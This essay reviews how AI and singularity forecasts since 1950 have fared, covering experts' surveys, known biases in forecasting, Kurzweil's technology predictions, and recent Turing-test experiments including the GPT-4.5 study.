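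The earliest forecast is Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that a computer would fool 30 per cent of its judges by 2000. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), published when he was a teenager, Yudkowsky extended the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, in 2021. He then allowed four years for a speed explosion like Solomonoff's, which puts his singularity in about 2025. In 2007 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that the gaps between great events in history keep halving, and extended the pattern to an "Omega point" in 2040. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses this as an example of a forecast that readers must study carefully to work out what would make it true.

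Many of the doubters appeared in IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity (2008), a collection of essays and short statements. The engineering magazine published more forecasts, including one from Hanson, in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017).

| Author | Year of statement | Event dated | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A computer fools 30 per cent of judges | 2000 | Judgement |
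| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century | Judgement |
| Moravec | 1988 | Hardware parity, supercomputer | Before 2010 | Hardware trend |
| Moravec | 1988 | Hardware parity, personal computer | 2030 | Hardware trend |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Hardware trend |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Hardware parity, then the singularity | 2021, then about 2025 | Hardware trend and feedback |
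| Broderick | 1997 | Upheaval in human history | About 2050, or maybe 2030 | Accelerating change |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Hardware trend and a guess about software |
| Moravec | 1998 | Machines match, then surpass, human intelligence | 2040, then 2050 | Stages of robot development |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Brain models and hardware |
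| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Price of computing |
| Schmidhuber | 2007 | Omega point | 2040 | Gaps between historical events |
| Brooks | 2008 | True artificial intelligence | Not before 2030 | Abilities still missing |
| Hofstadter | 2008 | Singularity | Not for a couple of centuries | Judgement |
| Moore | 2008 | Singularity | Not for a long time, if ever | Judgement |
| Hawkins | 2008 | Runaway growth in intelligence | Never | Limits on resources |
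| Hanson | 2017 | Computers as capable as the brain | Within about a century with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | Past progress in AI |

### Which dates fit the range?

Four of the dates for superintelligence or the singularity itself fall between 2030 and 2050: Broderick's, Schmidhuber's 2040, Kurzweil's 2045 and Moravec's 2050, which is on the edge. Roodman's median of 2047, based on the long record of economic output, is also in this range, though he didn't believe in it as a forecast.

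Good's and Yudkowsky's dates fall before 2030. Vinge's window ends in 2030, the first year of the supposed range, and its midpoint is 2017. Bostrom argued for a date in the first third of the century, so only the last few years of his period overlap with the range. The doubters either give dates after 2050 or give none.

The range fits forecasts of human-level AI rather better. Moravec's 2040 is in the middle of it, Kurzweil's 2029 misses it by a year, and the medians of all three opinion surveys from 2009 to 2013 fall inside it. But human-level AI is a different event from the singularity, and a date for one can easily be mistaken for a date for the other. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009), reporting on that year's Singularity Summit in New York, says Kurzweil predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2029, though that was the year in which he expected them to match it.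 The article adds that others expected this to take another 40 to 100 years, which would mean 2049 at the earliest.

### The sceptics of 2008

IEEE Spectrum asked ten prominent people in technology and science whether the singularity would happen. According to a blog on biology in science fiction, in *The Singularity: An IEEE Spectrum Special Report* (2008), only three thought it would come within 70 years: the modeller John Casti and the software entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman.

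The others differed in what they rejected. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and then a company that imitates the cortex in software, expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and thought it might happen quickly. He denied only that a runaway would follow, so he was predicting a singularity by Vinge's definition but not by Good's. He argued that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and that intelligence depends heavily on training and experience, which a better design can't replace.

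Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, doubted that machines would ever match the whole human being, including the hands, even if they became cleverer. He admitted that he didn't know why he felt so sceptical. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that imagining a future doesn't make it likely, and listed the domed cities and jet-pack commuting of his childhood. This is a fair objection to someone who has only imagined a future, but Moravec and Kurzweil had also done calculations. Pinker replied that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life and said that we would have seen it by now. That argument fails because the singularity depends on machines nobody has built yet.

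The science writer John Horgan made the most detailed case, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*. If the brain has a quadrillion synapses and each handles ten signals a second, it performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, which is Kurzweil's figure. Horgan expected supercomputers to pass it within a decade, and they did in three years. But he objected that nobody knew how the brain encodes information. It might use the rate at which neurons fire, the precise timing of their signals, many neurons firing in step, or several of these together. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told him that computation probably also goes on in genes and hormones, which could make the brain's real power many orders of magnitude higher. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to copy a brain, but a much smaller one for engineers who train a program on data.

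Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, expected a gradual change instead of a single event. He listed four things a true AI would need: a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's hands and an eight-year-old's grasp of other people. Getting all four might take ten years or a hundred. He strongly suspected it wouldn't happen before 2030.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), also written for the special report, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to deriving the singularity from exponential curves at all. Vinge partly agreed, writing that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment", but he stood by 2030 unless some catastrophe intervened.

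The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was closer to the middle. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he accepted that superintelligent machines and uploaded brains might exist a century later, but argued only that they were less likely than his readers thought.

Hanson based his estimate on asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent, and at a steady pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. But the pace was not steady, and much of the progress in language and vision came within a few years of his asking, once researchers began to train very large networks.

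### What the surveys found

Three surveys collected estimates from groups of people instead of relying on individual forecasters. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned people at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, and published the results in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), questioned people at a conference in Oxford. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, combined four polls that they ran in 2012 and 2013. In each survey, people gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that human-level AI would exist. The table shows the medians.

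| Survey | Who answered | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2009 | 21 people at the AGI conference | AI passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at the Oxford conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | AI does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

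Baum and his colleagues also asked what would happen if a government or donor gave the field $100 billion. The dates moved by only a few years, although the sum was misprinted as $1 billion on some forms. The respondents disagreed about the order in which machines would reach a schoolchild's level, pass the Turing test and do Nobel-quality science, but they agreed that superhuman ability would come last.

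Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 2040 among people at two AGI meetings, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors and about one in ten of the Greek members replied. People who find the question silly are probably less likely to answer it, so the true medians may have been later.

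None of the medians in the table is a date for the singularity. Müller and Bostrom asked separately how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. If the probability rises evenly between those points, it reaches 50 per cent after about 19 years. Counting from 2040, that gives 2059, which is outside the popular range of 2030 to 2050. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence only a 50 per cent chance of following within thirty years.

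### Ninety-five predictions and a mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala worked from published statements instead of questionnaires. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for it. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year when a probability distribution reached 50 per cent, and the median for a group of experts. If someone had dated only superintelligence, or only a partial AI, he used that date unchanged, reasoning that the two kinds were about equally common and the errors would roughly cancel.

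The dates varied widely, and forecasts made at the same time often differed by fifty years. The one cluster was at 16 to 25 years ahead, where 34 of the 95 predictions (36 per cent) put AI. These included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that the current forecasts were probably no better than the failed ones.

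They argued that this was to be expected, because experts tend to judge well when they face the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as chess players do. Someone who forecasts the first human-level AI waits decades for feedback and gets it only once.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In 2016, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained that the published data had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how people arrived at their predictions, and marked those that rested on "expert authority" instead of on a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Sotala agreed that this must have been what happened.

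Armstrong then sorted the data again by occupation. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54 per cent fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Half of the predictions by everyone else were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with only 8 per cent of those by AGI researchers. These differences don't show which group is right, and some groups contain very few predictions.

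The cluster was still present after the correction, but weaker. It also calls for caution because a window picked after seeing the data tends to look fuller than one picked beforehand. In his post *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong recalled that he set out to test the stereotype that people predict AI 20 to 30 years ahead. The data didn't fit that range very well, but they did fit 15 to 25 years.

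The cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead also can't explain why so many dates fall between 2030 and 2050. A writer in 1998 using that interval would have predicted AI between 2013 and 2023, while 2030 to 2050 was 32 to 52 years away. Kurzweil's 2029, Yudkowsky's 2021 and the midpoint of Vinge's window were each 24 or 25 years ahead when proposed, and all fall before 2030. Kurzweil's 2045 was 40 years ahead, and Moravec's 2040 was 42.

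### Just in time for the forecaster

In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to IEEE Spectrum's special report, Glenn Zorpette accused believers of predicting marvels in a period "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". Others had already made this charge more precisely. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected the dates that colleagues had given for uploading a human mind. In Brooks's retelling, each colleague's date fell at about the time that person would turn seventy.

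In 2007 Kevin Kelly formulated this as the Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the last moment when they could still be alive to see it. Kelly based the law on anecdotes.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's date of death. If the law held, the predicted date would be close to the expected date of death. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases, or 22 per cent. If the differences had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17 per cent would have fallen within that range by chance, so there is little sign of the law in the data.

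The well-known forecasters' ages at their predicted dates also vary widely. Kurzweil would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and Moravec would be 91 in 2040. Bostrom would be 60 in 2033, and Yudkowsky was about 42 in 2021. Vinge, born in 1944, died in 2024, six years before the end of his window.

A looser version of the claim is that people date the event within their own lives. They often do, but this proves very little. A forty-year-old who honestly expects AI in twenty years will usually live to see it, so a date within a forecaster's lifetime doesn't show whether the estimate was honest or hopeful. For a sixty-year-old, twenty years ahead is also roughly the end of life, and Kurzweil's 2029 fits both patterns equally well. Hope doesn't account for the cluster of dates, though it may have influenced individual forecasters.

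### Shared sums, shared reading and self-selection

A better explanation for the agreement is that many forecasters used the same numbers. Vinge and Bostrom both drew on Moravec's estimates, and Yudkowsky and Kurzweil made similar calculations. Markoff (2016), a New York Times reporter, wrote that the whole notion of the singularity depends on Moore's law.

Forecasts that share an input also share its errors. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power were much too low, every date that relied on it would be too early. Four such forecasts that agree are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one.

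Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, which takes steady work and money, from progress by insight, which takes an idea nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well, and Moore's law is the best example. But nobody can say when a mathematician will have the idea that solves a famous problem. These hardware calculations can all date human-level AI only if the rest of the work is grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument that it is.

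Shared arithmetic doesn't explain all the dates. Schmidhuber didn't use it to reach 2040, and the survey respondents were free to use any method or none. They had very likely read the earlier predictions, though. Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 were famous by 2009, and the survey medians of 2040 and 2050 fall on either side of 2045. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has long given an even chance of AGI by 2028. He said in a 2023 interview that he formed his view in about 2001, after reading one of Kurzweil's books, so his forecast isn't independent of Kurzweil's. Nobody asked the survey respondents what they had read, so it is unknown how far the same applies to them.

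The evidence for self-selection is clearer. People who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and publish a date. In Müller and Bostrom's polls, the AGI group expected it ten years earlier than the most-cited AI authors did, and in the corrected data, AGI researchers chose the near window twice as often as other AI researchers. People in the audience at the Singularity Summit that Forbes described had paid $498 each to attend.

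A database of predicted dates also leaves out most people who doubt that the predicted event will happen. Pinker and Rodgers gave no year, so they couldn't appear among the 95. In Donald Michie's survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, most doubted that human-level AI would exist within about forty years. They were right, while the confident public predictions of the period failed. The survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, but it is a single entry in Armstrong and Sotala's database.

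Selection explains why the published dates are early, and shared hardware calculations explain why several are close together. Copying probably strengthened the cluster after 2005. A preference for round numbers may also have contributed. Someone in 2000 who thought the event was several decades away, but likely to happen within the century, had few round dates to choose from, and 2030, 2040 and 2050 were the obvious ones.

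### How the forecasts of 2026 compare

Current forecasts differ even more than the old ones in which event they date. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and people with good forecasting records. In its latest figures, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median year for AGI is 2050. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel uses a strict definition, under which the system must outdo the top tenth of professionals across nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

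In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents also gave the year 2050, but the panel is dating something much harder. Müller and Bostrom asked only about a machine as good as a typical person at most professions. If the harder task now has the same date the easier one used to have, opinion has moved towards an earlier arrival. However, the panel's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median respondent gives that an 80 per cent chance. Together the two figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

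Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions that more closely match predictions in the old literature. The first is when a "weakly general" AI will pass a kind of Turing test and do well in certain exams and a video game. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028, just before Kurzweil's 2029 and twelve years earlier than the 2040 given at the AGI conference for the Turing test. The second question also requires the system to assemble a model car, so it needs capable hands. Its median was October 2032, eight years earlier than Moravec's 2040 for a robot with human intellectual abilities.

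AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, which no earlier forecaster did. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in a later update that year the group reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. The automated coder would come before human-level AI, because a machine could write all of a company's software and still be poor at most other jobs. It matters for the singularity because a self-improving machine must be good at software, among other things.

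Some people who run AI companies expect full human-level AI almost as soon. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The previous December he had said five to ten years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Very few people could pass this test. Inc. Russia reported that Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in November 2026. At the time, researchers were using AI to produce striking results in mathematics and physics, which had not yet been fully checked.

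Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, which would be within Vinge's window and well before the popular range.

The wording of a question still moves the answer by decades. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same group put full automation of every occupation at 2116, as ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports. The second question was about when automation would be technically possible, not when employers would adopt it, so most of the 69-year gap is hard to justify. A similar survey a year earlier had put the first date at 2060, so no single year from such a survey deserves much weight.

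The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the prediction comes without a definition, so nobody will be able to score it fairly. Benaich does score his other predictions, and of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Forecasts with clear criteria can be checked over a short period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and Todd had underestimated it too. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted within six months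 typically took six to eighteen. This is a reason to move the expert panel's 2050 earlier and Hassabis's dates a little later, but a limited one, because 18 months of progress on measurable tasks is weak evidence of how long the last and least measurable parts will take.

The expert panel's median date is 24 years away, as was the researchers' 2047 when they gave it in 2023, so both fall within Armstrong's old window. Forecasts from inside the companies have broken this pattern. In ten months, Hassabis shortened the wait he expected by at least two years, whereas the wait stays the same for a forecaster who always says "twenty years". Hassabis also told interviewers that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so his dates are partly advocacy.

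## Have the converging technologies advanced as forecast?

Many of the dates forecast for the technologies expected to bring about the singularity have passed, though most of those proposed for the singularity itself have not. Kurzweil made most of these technology forecasts. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and *The Singularity Is Near* added more forecasts in 2005.

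Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, limits his law of accelerating returns to information technologies, such as computing, communications and gene sequencing, because storing or sending one more bit takes almost no matter or energy. He never claimed that everything improves exponentially. Razors, for example, went from one blade to four, but he would not extend that trend to eight.

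### The price of a calculation

In 1999 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009. If graphics cards count, that happened a year early, when AMD launched a $199 card with that speed in 2008.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019, $4,000 in 1999 money would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate at the time for a human brain. This was far too optimistic. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares the forecast with an expensive Apple computer that performed 11 trillion calculations per second, and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. The ratio is actually about 1,800, but an Apple desktop was a poor way to buy computing power. Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 would have bought about five of the fastest consumer graphics cards of the time, which together fell short by a factor of about 300.

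Kurzweil's 1999 forecast implied a price of 20 cents for each trillion calculations per second, or about 40 cents in today's money. On a leading graphics card in 2025, six years after the forecast date, the price was about $19, nearly fifty times the inflation-adjusted forecast. The price is only about three times the forecast if we count the very low-precision 4-bit operations that newer cards offer for running AI models, but Kurzweil is very unlikely to have meant these in 1999.

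Kurzweil's figures for 2009 and 2019 require the price of computing to halve every ten months. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu compared 470 graphics cards sold between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of calculations a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. Computing has therefore kept getting cheaper exponentially, but these data show no sign of the shrinking doubling time that Kurzweil's law predicts.

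### Reading genes and changing them

Kurzweil claimed in 2010 that the cost of reading a base pair of DNA had halved every year since 1990. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a whole human genome since September 2001. The table compares its figures with what the cost would have been if it had halved every year from that date.

| Year | Cost if it halved every year | Actual cost |
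|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million | $95 million |
| 2006 | $3 million | $10 million |
| 2011 | $93,000 | $7,700 |
| 2022 | $57 | $525 |

Over the whole period, the cost of sequencing a genome halved about every fourteen months, close to the forecast of halving every year. Most of the fall came in a few years after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. In 2011 the cost was a twelfth of the level forecast for that year, but by 2022 it was nine times the forecast level. One manufacturer advertised sequencing for about $80 per genome in 2025, though that price mainly covers the chemicals.

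Progress in changing genes has been much slower. At the end of 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The treatment is for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. Doctors remove blood-forming cells from the patient, and technicians edit them to make a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth. The doctors return the cells after chemotherapy has cleared the patient's bone marrow. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The American list price was $2.2 million.

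In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby called KJ Muldoon with a gene editor designed for his rare mutation. They made it in about six months, which would have been impossible when Kurzweil was writing. But gene editing still works mainly in blood and liver cells, which are the easiest to reach, and on diseases with a single known genetic cause. Most cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia have no such single cause.

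*The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted a life expectancy of over 100 years by 2019. The worldwide figure that year was about 73, and it still is. Reading a genome produces information, and its price has fallen roughly as Kurzweil expected. But getting a treatment to the right cells in a living body and taking it through years of trials have not become a million times cheaper.

### Assemblers and nanorobots

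Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, although Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to provide tools against poverty and disease in the 2020s. One of the closest devices is a single molecule that David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described in 2017. It has an arm that moves another molecule between two reactive sites, and the chemists could make any of four products by moving the arm at different stages. The device works in a liquid and needs fresh chemicals at every step, so it doesn't settle Drexler's dispute with Smalley about factories that would work without a liquid.

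No doctor uses a nanorobot of the kind Kurzweil described. In 2018 researchers in China and Arizona folded DNA into tiny tubes that carried a clotting enzyme through the blood of mice. The tubes opened at the walls of tumour vessels and cut off the tumours' blood supply, but they have no motor, computer or radio. Kurzweil now expects nanorobots to enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and to help multiply intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports these predictions and adds that nobody has demonstrated such abilities.

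His forecast for nanotube computers also failed. He thought three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common form of circuit by 2019. That year, a team at MIT built a working nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, while the silicon chip in an ordinary phone had several billion.

Kurzweil's forecast that chips would become three-dimensional has held up better. Memory makers now stack more than two hundred layers of storage cells on one chip, and the fastest AI processors use stacks of memory chips joined by vertical wires. In 2010 Kurzweil cited early versions of this technique as evidence for his forecast. But manufacturers built these stacks from silicon by improving their existing methods.

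By his loose definition, which is based only on size, nanotechnology has been a great success. That definition would include every modern chip and the tiny fatty particles that carry the active ingredient in some Covid-19 vaccines, neither of which needs a molecular assembler.

### Wiring diagrams and implants

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that brain scanners were "doubling their overall spatial and temporal resolution each year" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*). Twenty doublings would have made them a million times better by 2025. Good hospital scanners of 2005 showed the living brain in blocks about a millimetre across. In 2024 a French scanner with one of the strongest magnets ever used on people produced images with details of 0.2 millimetres, in slices a millimetre thick. Each block is therefore about 25 times smaller in volume, and it still contains thousands of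 neurons.

Researchers have learned far more about wiring from dead brains, which they slice and photograph with electron microscopes. In 1986 they published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 an international group, FlyWire, published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's complete brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain more than 160,000 neurons, followed in 2025. Other groups have mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with roughly 500 million connections, and about the same volume of human cortex.

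A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, or about 19 doublings. Between the worm and the fly, the size of the largest complete diagram doubled about every four years. At that pace nobody would map a human brain before the 2100s, though two diagrams are too few for a trend and recent progress has been much faster. A diagram also leaves out how strong the connections are and how they change. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't predict everything the worm does.

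Brain implants help a small number of people. In 2024 surgeons and engineers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with motor neurone disease who had 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tried to talk, a computer worked out the words and spoke them in a copy of his old voice. It got about 97 per cent of the words right, from a vocabulary of 125,000, at around 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

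Neuralink put its first brain implant into a patient in January 2024, and twelve people had one by September 2025. They use it to control computers and, in some cases, robotic arms. The first patient moved a cursor at about 8 bits per second, less than a tenth the speed of the link that Vinge described in 1993 as a modest help for stroke patients. These devices restore part of a lost ability, but none yet makes a healthy person think faster or remember more, as the interface route to superintelligence requires.

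### Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's best-known forecast still open is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass by then. The stake is $20,000, and the Long Now Foundation, which runs a register of long-term bets, will give it to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about learning. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn chiefly by living in a body, and that a computer couldn't get this knowledge by reading. Kurzweil thought that engineers would learn the brain's methods from scans, and that a machine using those methods could then read everything people had written.

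The rules are much stricter than those of most tests that appear in the news. As Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets them out, a trial works like this:

- A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human competitors whom the judges do not know.
- Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
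- All four try to seem human, and all may lie about their lives.
- At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human.
- The judges also rank all four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Even a computer that no judge could tell from a person would often fail the last condition. If all three judges ranked at random, it would meet the condition only about 56 per cent of the time. A session consists of at least three trials, and the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass three out of three, it would fail more than four times in five.

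### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Turing proposed a simpler standard, based on a parlour game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman by written messages and tries to work out which is the woman. He asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted pass mark of fooling 30 per cent of judges in five minutes was Turing's prediction for about the year 2000, not his criterion.

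In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats, and its promoters announced that it had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil tried the program, published his conversation with it and was unimpressed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

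Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better test. They released the results in March 2025 and later published them in the journal PNAS. The participants, 126 students and 158 paid volunteers recruited through a website, played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, the program would win half the games.

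| Program | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports from the journal version that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the real person, while Llama's result was too close to half to distinguish from chance. The low scores of ELIZA and GPT-4o show that interrogators were paying at least some attention.

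Jones and Bergen told the winning programs to behave like a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won only about a third of its games. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Most interrogators relied on small talk, which language models do very well.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a smaller test in Finnish. The researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 47 per cent of the time and wrong 44 per cent, and the rest were undecided. There were too few games to rule out a real advantage for the judges, since the data are also compatible with judges being right in about 64 per cent of games and wrong in 28 per cent.

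Neither study settles the bet. Kurzweil's judges would have two hours with each candidate and would presumably know the usual signs of a language model. Jones and Bergen allowed at most five minutes, so their interrogators couldn't ask about something the program had said an hour earlier. They also had to choose which of two candidates was human, whereas Kurzweil's judges may call any number of the four candidates human.

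If a program could still fool each judge 73 per cent of the time after two hours, it would fool at least two of three judges in 82 per cent of trials. Nobody has published a test that shows whether it could. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) asks about this bet, and in August 2025 the combined forecast of 525 users gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

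Kapor's argument is already much weaker. Programs trained mainly on text can talk about hangovers, annoying flatmates and the weather well enough to pass, at least briefly, for someone who has experienced them. The long interviews would test whether they can keep this up through two hours of hard questions about having a body.

### What the systems of late 2026 can do

The Turing test measures imitation, but systems in use by late 2026 can do much more than imitate people. They translate, explain pictures and write much of the software at the companies that build them. Mathematicians use them on previously unsolved problems. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

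Rodney Brooks's 2008 list of four childhood abilities is useful for checking what programs still lack. Programs have clearly passed a four-year-old's language ability, and they can name far more objects in most photographs than any toddler can. They often describe other people's beliefs and feelings well, though it's hard to tell whether this is understanding or imitation.

Manual dexterity remains the most obvious failure. No robot on sale can walk into an unfamiliar house and cook, tidy up and dress a child as reliably as a person. Programs also still present false statements as fact, and an early mistake in a long task can ruin the rest of it. Cunningham and colleagues found the same unevenness in AI research. A person with this mix of abilities would seem very strange, so it is hard to say how close such a system is to human level.

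### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true?

Stuart Armstrong, who published a study of AI forecasts with Kaj Sotala in 2012, asked volunteers to rate all the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so that the result would not depend on a few chosen hits or misses. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine raters in random order. The raters made 531 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group on Youtopia, a website for volunteer work, rated the same predictions, but not in random order.

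In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 raters, who made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements about 2019. The table combines the results, taken from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, with those for 2009.

| Predictions for | Statements | Raters | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 172 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
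| 2009 | 172 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil rated his own predictions for 2009 far higher. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together gave him a score of 86 per cent. In an earlier count he had claimed a score of 102 out of 108.

Part of the difference comes from how late predictions were counted. Kurzweil calls a forecast "essentially correct" if what it described arrived within a few years, because he had made his forecasts by decade. One example is a telephone that translates speech. But Armstrong's raters also allowed some delay, counting a prediction for 2009 as true if it was true by 2011.

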